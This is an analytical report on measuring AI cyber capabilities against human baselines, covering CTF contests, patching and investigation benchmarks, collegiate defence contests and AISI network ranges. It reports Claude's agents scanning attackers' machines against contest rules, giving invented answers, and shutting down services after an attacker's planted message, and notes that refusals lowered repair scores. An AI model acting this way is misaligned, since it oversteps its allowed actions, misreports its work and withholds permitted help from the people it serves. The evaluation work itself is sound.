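When teams have equal scores, the faster one ranks higher. In the AI vs Human contest, the four best agents in Petrov and Volkov's results all solved 19 of 20 challenges, and their places ranged from 20th to 33rd because of speed alone. Claude started 32 minutes late because of a house move. Anthropic calculates that if Claude had started on time, it would have come 22nd instead of 30th, and first among the AI teams.

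Agents also rank higher early in a contest than at the end. In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and fell to 39th. CAI was 22nd in Cyber Apocalypse when its operators stopped it after three hours, and it had dropped to 859th by the end.

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), of Alias Robotics, rely heavily on such early placings when they call CTFs "a solved game" for good agents in *Cybersecurity AI*. In an industrial-systems contest run by the company Dragos, CAI led after seven to eight hours but finished sixth. The researchers attribute the fall to a planned stop after 24 of the 48 hours. But by their own account, CAI scored its last points at hour 20 and could not solve the two remaining challenges, one of which no team solved, so the stop may have made little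 difference. CAI reached 10,000 points only ten minutes before the fastest human team.

The choice of tasks can favour agents too. For AI vs Human, Petrov and Volkov used 20 challenges, all in cryptography or reverse engineering, that an agent could solve on its own machine. They set the difficulty so that one of their agents would solve about half. Another of their agents, based on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, solved 19 of them. A week later, in Cyber Apocalypse, the same agent solved 5 of 62. About two-thirds of those challenges required interacting with another machine, which the agent's software was not built to do.

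Contests also provide human working times. Hack The Box measures the median participant's time from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. From these times, Petrov and Volkov estimate that agents had a 50 per cent time horizon of about one hour in March 2025. Peters's estimate was six minutes, and the gap supports his suspicion that relying on the fastest teams' times made the horizon look too short.

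### How close the contests come to undergraduates

None of these contests compares a model with undergraduates alone. The entrants in Airbnb's contest were professionals, and picoCTF's global ranking includes schoolchildren, university students and independent adults. Earlier comparisons of models with CSAW teams also used a field that wasn't restricted to undergraduates.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) held a 24-hour capture-the-flag (CTF) contest on a university campus, which they describe in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. It had 17 new challenges, most of them as hard as typical CSAW challenges or slightly harder. Of the 95 contestants, 41 took part in the study. Of those 41, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered a CTF before.

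The researchers also ran four agents on the same challenges, each with three Claude models and up to three attempts per challenge. The best combination, a commercial security agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place. Claude Code with the same model solved 11 and would have come third. Older research agents using this model solved fewer challenges, with the NYU CTF Bench agent solving seven and the Cybench agent only three.

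This shows that by late 2025 a good agent could outscore nearly all the teams in a mostly undergraduate contest. It does not show how the agent compares with unaided students, because participants in the study had a chat assistant with the same three Claude models, which contributed to many of their points. They most often gave it the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When it suggested a command, they typically ran it and reported the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of its suggestions after reviewing them.

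Using the assistant well took skill. Of the participants who knew little about CTFs, 85 per cent of those who also knew little about AI solved at most one challenge, while 91 per cent of those with AI experience solved several. The best agent lost to one team that had both people and AI, and it improved when a person helped it. In one reverse-engineering challenge, it had used its whole budget trying to open a program that needed a screen, which its machine lacked. In a later attempt, a person told it to study the program's code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. Solving this challenge and one more raised the agent's score to 5,700 points, above every human team's.

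CSAW now runs a contest for solving challenges with language models. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 2025 standard track, which drew mostly university students. Teams had ten days to solve 16 challenges and could direct a model themselves, build an agent that worked alone, or combine the two.

| Way of working | Teams | Average solved | Range |
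|---|---|---|---|
| Person directs the model | 17 | 2.7 | 1 to 8 |
| Agent works alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5 to 6 |
| Both combined | 3 | 7.7 | 5 to 9 |

The two smaller groups have too few teams to support firm conclusions, and the teams that built agents may have been more skilled, as Xi and colleagues acknowledge. Their breakdown by challenge adds up to 3.2 solves per team in the first group, not 2.7. The averages cover only the 22 of 38 participating teams that had at least one valid solve.

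The study has no group without AI, because the rules required teams to find every flag with a model's help. In 29 of 48 conversations from teams that directed a model themselves, the model led the work and the person mostly asked for the answer. Only one conversation showed a person planning the solution independently. Another language model classified the conversations, and human reviewers agreed with it on 12 of the 15 they checked.

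No contest or study here reports how a group of undergraduates working without AI scored on new tasks that a model also attempted. That comparison is needed to call a model's skill "undergraduate level."

### Human scores that include AI help

By 2026 the same problem affected open contests, where organisers cannot see which tools people use. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by the Carnegie Mellon team behind picoCTF, compared six years of results and found a sharp break in 2026.

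| Measure | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71% to 92% (2021 to 2025) | 100% |
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,500 (2025) | 0 |
| Hard challenges solved across the whole field | 5% to 7% | Over 18% |
| Median time until someone solved a hard challenge | About 40 minutes (2025) | 5 minutes |
| US middle- and high-school teams that solved a hard challenge | About 1 in 5 (2025) | 1 in 2 |

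The top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so their ranking depended only on speed. Nearly half of the active first-time participants solved a hard challenge, compared with 20 to 26 per cent in most earlier years.

Kearns and colleagues infer AI use from the timing and pattern of the results, not from direct observation, after considering easier challenges, leaked flags and a more talented field as other explanations. Leaks usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but in 2026 the strongest teams solved new challenges within minutes of the start.

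A smaller field may explain part of the difference. The 2026 contest had 2,978 teams, while Anthropic counted 10,460 the year before. If the two counts are comparable, many casual entrants did not return, which would raise the average solve rate. But that would not explain why the first solves came so much faster or why 50 teams got perfect scores, so AI help remains the most likely main cause.

Some participants used agents. The organisers' records show automated scanning and wrong flags submitted faster than a person could type them. Several people who faced disqualification complained that their agents had found fake flags online and submitted them without their knowledge.

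Other contests changed in similar ways, according to the July 2026 review by Macaulay and colleagues. They say that serious competitors effectively had to use AI at DiceCTF 2026, a prominent international contest with no policy on it. RitzSec, which allowed limited use, banned about a hundred teams after checking their written solutions, their timing and whether they had submitted made-up flags. The organisers of a university contest for beginners told the reviewers that language models were not much help. The reviewers then ran their own agent on the challenges, and it solved twenty in under ten minutes.

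### Challenges that still resisted agents

Macaulay and colleagues also list the kinds of challenge that agents could and could not reliably solve in mid-2026.

| Category | Reliably solved | Still resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Known attacks on common schemes, adapted to the challenge | Advanced lattice and elliptic-curve schemes, and problems that need new mathematics |
| Web | Common flaws, including several chained together | Flaws in the rules of one particular application, bugs that depend on exact timing, and heavily disguised code |
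| Binary exploitation | Most standard memory flaws, and many browser flaws | The hardest challenges on operating-system kernels, and obscure targets with few public write-ups |

Binary exploitation had changed the most. In the 2025 CSAW contest for language models, no team solved three of the five binary-exploitation challenges. At the DiceCTF qualifier in 2026, models solved every challenge in the category except one on the Linux kernel. The teams at DiceCTF were far more experienced, so better models account for only part of the difference.

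At Insomni'hack, another contest that season, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three were hard for software for reasons that had little to do with security knowledge. One involved about eight gigabytes of data that the organisers had to hand out in person, another was a video game on a physical console, and the third required tricking the organisers face to face.

The list is based on a few contests, the reviewers' own experience as players and three interviews, so it is a rough guide. The reviewers explain the limit in cryptography by arguing that models recombine familiar patterns and cannot produce new mathematical reasoning. Contest results cannot establish a claim that general, and GPT-5's attack on the purpose-built "Empties" scheme in 2025 is some evidence against it. The reviewers expect resistant designs to stay resistant for only a season or two, until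 the solutions are online and enter training data.

### Which human baselines remain

An open contest in 2026 ranks an agent against people who may be using equally good agents. If other contestants adopt better tools, an unchanged model's rank will fall. An evaluator who took the 2026 picoCTF field as a sample of student ability would set the human level too high and underestimate models relative to students.

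Some human competitors used AI in 2025 too. Reworr and colleagues observed that at least a quarter of participants at another event used it. Claude's ranks that spring may therefore slightly understate how it compared with unaided people.

Results from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 avoid this problem, but there is a high risk that their challenges are in the models' training data. Evaluators therefore can't get both new tasks and reliable human scores from open contests.

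Separate scoreboards for players who declare that they used no AI would help if enough players entered honestly. KalmarCTF tried one but offered no prizes on it. Supervised finals are more reliable. The UK Cyber Team's final gave players locked-down laptops that blocked even copy and paste, although one player still reached an AI feature through a search page before the organisers caught them. But Macaulay and colleagues point out that such supervision does not work for online qualifiers, where most people compete. Finalists are also a small, highly selected group, so their scores are a poor guide to the skill of ordinary students.

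The most direct fix would be to have a representative group of undergraduates attempt new challenges under supervision and without AI, and to run the model on the same challenges before anyone publishes solutions. Uplift trials already include people working without a model, but they are designed to measure how much the model helps.

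## Tests of defensive skill

A capture-the-flag challenge ends when the solver submits the right string, but defensive work rarely has such a clear end. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) points out that someone investigating a break-in has to work out who was involved, where it happened and how it unfolded. An investigator may get only some of this right. Defenders also have to keep services running. A test that counted only blocked attacks would reward switching off a website, since that stops every attack on it.

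False alarms matter too. In most CTFs a wrong flag costs nothing, whereas every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Attacks are also rare among the events that a company's computers record. Let b be the share of events that belong to an attack, r the share of those that a model flags, and f the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake. The share of its alarms that are real is then

r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

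Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 events belong to an attack, and a model flags 90 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only 8 per cent of its alarms are real. If it flagged 0.1 per cent of the harmless events instead, 47 per cent of its alarms would be real. Simple accuracy is a poor score for this kind of work, because a model that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9 per cent of the events.

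### Finding flaws in code

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 40 known flaws in 25 real software systems. Companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each flaw. The test has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching each flaw.

In the detection task, the agent receives the system's code, access to a running copy and any user accounts it needs, but no hint about what is wrong. It must return a script that exploits a flaw. The grader runs the script on the current version of the system and on versions in which the developers have repaired one of the known flaws. If the script works on the current version and fails on a repaired one, the agent has found that flaw.

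One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers. It let any user delete another customer's project because the code never checked whether the user was allowed to. A successful agent wrote a script that logged in to one account and deleted a project belonging to another. The same script failed once the check was in place.

A script also passes if it does certain kinds of damage, such as making the server unavailable. An agent gets no credit for finding a real but unrecorded flaw unless its script does such damage. The task does not measure defence separately from attack, because the agent proves its discovery with a working exploit.

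The best of eight agents, OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI with the o3 model, succeeded on 5 of 40 tasks within three attempts, and two agents found nothing. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents the general type of weakness, the total value of the flaws the eight agents found rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

### Patches that stop the crash and patches that fix the flaw

BountyBench's patching task gives the agent a description of the flaw, the code and the running system, and the agent must change the code to remove the flaw. The grader restarts the system with the changed code and checks that normal functions such as registration and login still work. It then runs a known exploit, which must fail. In Lunary's case, a successful agent added a condition that the project must belong to the user's own organisation.

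Codex CLI patched 36 of the 40 flaws within three attempts, both with o3 and with the smaller o4-mini. Claude Code patched 35. Patching is easier than detection here because the agent knows what to fix. The rewards for the 36 flaws that o3 patched total only $14,152, so o3 apparently missed the flaw with the largest reward.

The grading is also lenient because the benchmark normally has only one exploit for each flaw. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch may pass without fully removing the flaw, or may break something the checks do not cover.

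*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference stricter grading makes, using 11 agents and 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. Many patching tests give the agent one input that crashes the program and accept any patch that stops this crash. *PatchBench* added related inputs that also crash the flawed program. On ordinary inputs, the patched program had to run without memory errors and give the same results as a correctly repaired version. The patch also had to pass the project's own tests.

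| What the patch must do | Pass rate of the top three agents |
|---|---|
| Stop the original crash | Over 97% |
| Also stop related crashes | 75% to 82% |
| Also preserve normal behaviour | About half |

Across all 11 agents, the first check alone overstated the share of solved tasks by a factor of 1.83 on average.

The agent's patch for a flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, passed the first check but was still wrong. One part of mruby translates a program into instructions, and another part runs them. When a command has many arguments, the first part should pack them into a list, but in one situation it miscounted and left them separate. The second part then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it should not have touched. The developers corrected the count. The agent instead added a safeguard where the crash occurred. This stopped the reported crash,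 but similar commands could still trigger the same error, and in some cases the program kept running with the wrong arguments and gave no warning.

Agents often patch where the crash appears. Shen and colleagues examined 92 cases from an older set of public flaws in which the developers had fixed the flaw outside the functions named in the crash report. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol still changed the named functions in 64 per cent of its patches.

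The older set also showed signs of contamination. On average, a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' patches. Some of this similarity may be coincidence, because there are few ways to write a missing boundary check. To make memorised answers less useful, PatchBench moves old flaws into newer versions of the same software and alters the code around them.

PatchBench deliberately uses flaws that must be fixed somewhere other than where the program crashes, so its pass rates are probably lower than they would be for typical flaws. Sixty-seven of the 213 tasks were not solved by any agent, and raising the spending limit did not help.

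### Tests that combine finding and patching

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), in which teams built systems to find and patch flaws automatically. The contest used 63 handwritten flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Even there, according to an analysis cited by Shen and colleagues, between 16 and 38 per cent of patches from Claude Code and Team Atlanta, one of the entrants, were wrong although they had passed every automatic check. The top three AIxCC systems were also among the 11 agents in PatchBench.

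Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) gives more recent scores. It has 60 tasks in finding flaws and 56 in patching them, all based on crashes in open-source programs. In the finding tasks, the agent receives the source code and the compiled program and must return a file that crashes the program. The file should not crash the repaired version. In the patching tasks, the agent receives the crashing file and a crash report and must edit the code. The grader checks that the file no longer causes the error and compares the edited program's behaviour with that of the official repaired version on hidden inputs.

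On 5 November 2026 a model called Wonder had the highest overall score, at 80.4 per cent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at 78.0 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 77.9. If the top score came from a single pass over the 116 tasks, its 95 per cent Wilson interval would be 72 to 87 per cent, a range that includes the scores of more than a dozen other models.

The open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 75.2 per cent on CyberBench, five points behind the leader. In July it was much further behind on ExploitBench, where it completed none of the browser exploits. CyberBench is an easier test, because making a program crash is easier than using the crash to take control of the machine. Open-weight models may therefore be closer to the best closed models in this kind of defensive work than in advanced attacks.

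Refusals also lower some closed models' scores, because Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure. Safeguards meant to hinder attackers can evidently also make a model refuse to repair code. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.1 per cent, below 44 of the 48 models listed, although AISI found that, with its safeguards disabled, it could break into a hardened company network. It spent about four minutes on an average task, compared with 12 for GPT-6 Sol, which suggests that it often declined or gave up early. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4 per cent in its standard version and 74.6 per cent in one labelled "CVP", which presumably refuses less.

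*CWE-bench* (2026) sets a more realistic task. The agent receives a real code repository and must find and repair a flaw without being told its location or type. The patch counts only if it blocks the exploit and preserves the program's behaviour. The benchmark has 100 public tasks and another 150 kept private to test agents on material they cannot have seen. Its results show that agents with similar pass rates can differ in cost, in how much they gain from retries and in the types of weakness they handle.

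Finding vulnerabilities does not improve security until someone fixes them. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that vulnerabilities were easier to find than ever. Partners in its Project Glasswing had found many, but the company said this had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Investigating an intrusion

In an investigation test, the model usually starts with an alert and records of activity on the computers involved, and must report what happened. Reports vary in wording and order, so the grader cannot simply compare them with a stored answer.

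*SIR-Bench* (2026) solves this by breaking each investigation into separate key findings and checking whether the agent reports them. The attacks were simulated under controlled conditions and experts confirmed the findings, so what really happened is known. The benchmark defaults to "no security activity" unless the agent produces concrete evidence beyond the alert's details.

Suppose an alert reports an employee's account signing in from an unfamiliar country. The records show that ten minutes later the account created a new access key and copied 200 files. The key findings would be the access key and the copied files. An agent that only wrote "someone signed in from an unfamiliar country, and the account may be compromised" would get no credit, because it has repeated the alert. In another case the employee might be travelling, and an agent that reported an attack would be wrong, so an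 agent cannot score well by calling everything an attack.

SIR-Bench has 794 test cases, but they derive from only 129 incident patterns, so they provide less evidence than 794 unrelated incidents would.

In March 2026, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* noted a lack of systematic studies of incident analysis, while evaluations in areas such as penetration testing were growing in number. It warned that organisations may weaken their security by adopting models for this work too quickly. Evidence about attack skill is therefore a poor substitute for evidence about investigation, especially because an investigator's mistake can do others more harm than an attacker's, for example by leaving an intruder in the network.

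### Claude in collegiate defence contests

The closest comparison with students comes from the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), a series of US contests for university teams. Each team of eight defends a company network against professional attackers and keeps its websites, mail servers and other services available, according to Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense*. Teams must also complete business tasks, such as setting up a new service or writing a security policy. They earn points for responding to threats, keeping services available and answering business requests, among other things, according to CRA's *21st Annual National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC)*.

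Claude has taken part in at least four of these events.

| Event | Claude's place | Differences from the student teams |
|---|---|---|
| Western Regional qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | Attackers targeted Claude less aggressively |
| Western Regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | No physical devices to defend |
| Western Regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | 30 to 40 agents, and no physical devices to defend |
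| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | Up to 32 agents, with two attackers assigned to them |

The first result, from an eight-hour qualifier, is the most quotable but the least informative. In *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), Anthropic calls the qualifier a preliminary experiment and says the attackers went easier on Claude than on the human teams. In the regional contest seven weeks later, Claude finished ahead of three student teams, but it did not have to protect equipment such as security cameras, an advantage Anthropic acknowledges.

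Some of Claude's failures had little to do with security knowledge. One server in the regional contest played an animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. The text characters that formed the fish filled Claude's limited working memory. The software then summarised the session for a fresh copy of Claude, but the goal of logging in was lost. Anthropic researcher Keane Lucas told Axios that a person would have pressed Control-C to stop the animation (*Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*, 2025).

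Claude also had trouble working for many hours. Anthropic told it to save a summary of its progress to a file whenever its memory was nearly full, and this usually worked. In the qualifier, however, Claude eventually stopped doing useful work and filled its status reports with philosophy. Anthropic says it does not fully understand why. One report cited a website that was down and a sales system that nobody could use as examples of good security. A test that counted only intrusions would not have penalised these outages.

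Part of the difference between the two contests in 2025 came from the tools. In the qualifier, the researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated program for running commands. For the regional, they gave it an interface closer to what a person sees and assigned separate copies to jobs such as securing machines and responding to incidents. Anthropic reports that Claude then kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to human teams.

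*Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, by a member of the attacking team (qweary, 2026), reports a different result at the next year's regional contest. Claude's agents kept fewer services running than most student teams did. The writer estimates that the agents answered more business requests than all the other teams combined, but the organisers judged over half of the answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

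The attackers also sent a message suggesting that Claude look more closely at some of its services and files. The agents apparently concluded that the attackers had taken over those services and began shutting them down. They eventually corrected the mistake but lost a lot of time. Later, the agents scanned the attackers' own machines, which the rules forbid. This detailed account comes from one participant, qweary, who helped send the message and had built a competing AI tool for the attackers.

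At the national final a month later, Claude's agents finished ahead of four of the ten student teams. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes the students as elite, and nearly all the teams had won a regional contest. Two attackers, using AI agents of their own, concentrated on Claude's network while their colleagues attacked the students, so Claude and the students did not face identical attacks.

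Claude's rankings in 2025 and 2026 do not show how much the models improved, because it faced different competitors each year. Some of the human competitors in the 2026 regional also had AI help, since Anthropic had offered each student team $100 of Claude usage. An AI team of more than 30 agents is also hard to compare with a team of eight students, and even harder to compare with one student.

Neither the CCDC results nor the defensive benchmarks define an undergraduate level, and no accepted scale appears to do so. The contests support the narrower conclusion that, by spring 2026, a large group of Claude agents could defend a network about as well as a middling team of selected students, though the agents had different strengths and failed in some ways that students probably would not.

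### Attack and defence by the same model

BountyBench allows a direct comparison of exploiting and patching because each agent attempts both on the same 40 flaws. Two models each ran in their own developer's coding tool and in a simpler agent that Zhang and colleagues based on Cybench's agent.

| Model and agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 in Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
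| o3 in the simpler agent | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the simpler agent | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much better at patching than at exploiting in its developer's tool, but slightly better at exploiting in the simpler agent. o3's patching score differed by 55 percentage points depending on the tool. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial tools help with patching because their makers designed them for reading and editing code. Refusals may also have lowered some exploit scores, since o3 refused 14.1 per cent of the time in Codex CLI and almost never in the simpler agent.

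These results date from early 2025 and cannot show whether either model is inherently better at attack or defence. Exploit scores have since risen quickly in at least one area. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* describes a test on smart contracts, which are programs that control digital assets on a blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent at exploiting flaws in them, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released just over six months earlier. OpenAI says many of the flaws were still hard for agents to find and fix.

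*Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compared attack and defence in live matches. In an attack-and-defence CTF, two teams receive identical vulnerable machines, and each team protects its own while trying to break into the other's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, and both teams used Alias Robotics' agent CAI with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran 23 matches of 15 minutes on Hack The Box, giving results for 46 teams.

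| What counts as success | Teams that succeeded | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the opponent's machine | 13 of 46 (28.3%) | 17% to 43% |
| Defence: repairing at least one flaw | 25 of 46 (54.3%) | 40% to 68% |
| Defence: repairing a flaw and keeping all services available | 11 of 46 (23.9%) | 14% to 38% |
| Defence: the same, with no intrusion at any point | 7 of 46 (15.2%) | 8% to 28% |

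Defence succeeded almost twice as often as attack when repairing one flaw counted as success, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When the team also had to keep its services available, the success rate for defence fell by more than half and its advantage disappeared. Under the strictest rule, attack succeeded more often, although with 46 teams this difference could easily be due to chance. Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference under either of the stricter rules, but this does not show that the model is equally good at attack and defence.

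The defending agent also started with full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent knew only the address of its target. The strictest rule gives defenders credit for intrusions that failed because the attacker was weak, so a better attacker would lower the defence score even if the defending agent did the same work.

In 8 of the 11 matches that had a winner, the winning team won by keeping its services running for longer or breaking fewer of them. The other three wins came from capturing flags. The remaining 12 matches were draws, and in most of these neither side captured a flag. In their version of the contest, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tell the defending agent to back up any file before changing it and to check regularly that its services still work.

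## Simulated attacks on whole networks

Most of the tests described so far involve attacking a single program or machine. A break-in at a company usually passes through several machines, because the computer that an attacker can reach from outside seldom holds valuable data. Evaluators test this kind of attack on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete many linked steps. In early 2025, models that Anthropic placed near undergraduate level could not complete such attacks on their own. By the end of 2026, two OpenAI models could take control of a hardened network, although they started from a better position than AISI had intended.

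### What single challenges leave out

The 2017 theft of personal data from the credit reporting agency Equifax shows how an attack on a whole network differs from a CTF challenge. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers entered two of the company's web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. On one of the servers they found passwords that let them into the database servers, and they copied data from 48 databases. A CTF challenge might cover the first of these steps, but the player would already know the server's address and that the server had a flaw.

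Someone attacking a whole network has to find out which computers exist, which of them can reach one another and which are worth attacking. A password from one machine may only become useful hours later on another, so the attacker has to keep a record of it and recognise when to use it. When a step fails, the cause may be a typing error, an unsuitable method or a target with no flaw, and each calls for a different response.

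Players can solve many CTF challenges without taking over a computer, for example by decoding a file in a typical cryptography task. Ghanem (2025) writes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI moved from adapting public CTFs to building its own ranges because the CTFs lacked realism and complexity. He also says that CTFs poorly represent defenders' monitoring.

### How failures add up over many steps

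Suppose an attack needs n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the first failure ends the attempt. The probability of completing the attack is then pⁿ, and the average number of steps completed per attempt is p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p). The table applies these formulas to an attack of 32 steps, the length of one of AISI's ranges.

| Success per step | Whole attack | Average steps completed |
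|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

A model that solves nine out of ten single challenges looks very capable, but with the same success rate at each step it would almost never complete the attack. To have an even chance, it would need a success rate of nearly 98 per cent at each step.

Real agents differ from this model in several ways, most importantly in that they can retry failed steps. If an agent gets one retry at each step and the two attempts are independent, a success rate of 90 per cent per step becomes 1 − 0.1², or 99 per cent, and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3 to 72 per cent. An agent that notices each failure and retries once therefore does as well here as one that makes a tenth as many errors but never retries.

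Retries help less when the failures have a common cause. An agent that does not know how to carry out a step will fail at it every time. If it always succeeds at 31 steps and never at the remaining one, its average success rate per step is 97 per cent. The formula would give it a 36 per cent chance of completing the attack, but its real chance is zero unless there is a way around that step. Mistakes can also carry over to later steps, for example when an agent records a wrong address and relies on it. Each retry also uses part of the token budget.

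### Incalmo and the failures of 2025

In Anthropic's tests of March 2025, Claude needed a purpose-built toolkit called Incalmo to attack larger networks, which had about 50 hosts (individual computers). Anthropic found that with Incalmo, Claude and other models could follow simple instructions and reproduce an attack similar to the Equifax theft.

Singer, Lucas and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, developed Incalmo and tested it on 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. They modelled the networks partly on reports of real attacks. An attack counted as successful if it obtained at least one critical asset, such as the contents of a sensitive database.

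Singer and colleagues first ran existing agent software on ten of the networks, using Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with five attempts for most combinations. The agents obtained data in only two of the networks. To find out why, the researchers compared the agents' logs with reference solutions. The best existing system, a simple command-line agent with instructions that an expert had helped to write, carried out between 1 and 30 per cent of the necessary tasks, depending on the model and network.

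The agents spent some of their effort on tasks unrelated to the goal. They also sometimes chose a sensible task but got the commands wrong, or used unreliable methods to keep control of machines they had already entered. The output of earlier commands filled their working memory as the attack went on. These are mostly failures of exploration, execution and record-keeping, skills that a short challenge hardly tests.

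With Incalmo, the model decides what to do next in general terms, such as exploring part of the network, and specialised software carries out the task with established tools. Other software tracks what the attacker has learned and which machines it controls, so the model can look this up.

With Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 for the command-line agent. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees. Incalmo also succeeded in most networks with smaller models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Singer and colleagues conclude that Incalmo's design mattered more than model size.

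The toolkit's ready-made actions do not seem to be enough without a model to plan their use. Caldera, a conventional attack-testing program with more than 1,000 stored actions and no language model, also made little progress on the ten networks in the first test. However, Caldera's actions differ from Incalmo's, so the comparison cannot isolate the model's contribution. The networks contained only known types of flaw, and the same team built the toolkit and the benchmark, so Incalmo's success rate might be lower on networks that other people designed.

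The result means that an "undergraduate" label based on a model's unaided score could greatly understate what a person with good tools could do with the model. Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code, partly so that defenders could test their own networks. Anthropic expected newer models to plan better and need less of the toolkit's help.

Anthropic and Pattern Labs tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks ranging from single CTF challenges to complex simulated networks (*Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4*, 2025). Opus 4 was better than earlier models at finding flaws and carrying out multi-step attacks. It was also more likely to change an approach that was not working, whereas earlier models had kept repeating theirs.

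It struggled most with keeping to a long plan when it met an unexpected obstacle. Anthropic's post gives no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. But the description fits the arithmetic above, in which better recovery from failed steps makes long attacks much more feasible. It also suggests that long-term planning remained a problem after the models had become good at individual steps.

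### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small company network. The agent has to explore the network and move from machine to machine until it can steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps, which AISI groups into 9 milestones. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person about 20 hours, well beyond the 12-hour limit of its narrow tasks. AISI does not use the ranges to calculate time horizons.

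Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in AISI's time-horizon tests. The original agent had the usual Kali Linux tools and some additional security software. The models were still making progress when they reached the token limit, so the results below probably understate what they could do with more tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. A month later, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

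| Model | Reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not reported |

In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. If all steps were equally difficult, these averages would correspond to success rates of about 97.6 and 95.3 per cent per step, including any retries, so a difference of little more than two percentage points per step would be enough to produce the six-step gap. At those rates, Mythos Preview would have a 46 per cent chance of completing the attack and Opus 4.6 would have a 21 per cent chance. Mythos Preview actually completed it in three of ten attempts, and Opus 4.6 in none of ten. Both results are lower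 than predicted, but chance could explain the differences.

The average number of steps completed is still a poor measure of whether an agent can finish an attack. An agent that always stops at step 22 can have the same average as one that sometimes finishes and sometimes stops early, but only the second ever steals the data. Easy and hard steps also count equally toward the average.

"Cooling Tower", the other range, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so AISI did not take the failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version completed the range three times, which no model had done even once before.

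Taken alone, the rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent Wilson intervals are 11 to 60 per cent and 31 to 83 per cent. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concludes that a developer can substantially raise a model's measured ability between two versions with the same name, so a result that names the model may also need a version or test date.

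Both ranges are easier targets than a well-run company. The agent starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### Zero Energy

AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, when building its next ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to design and build, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, it has separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual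 machines for signs of attack.

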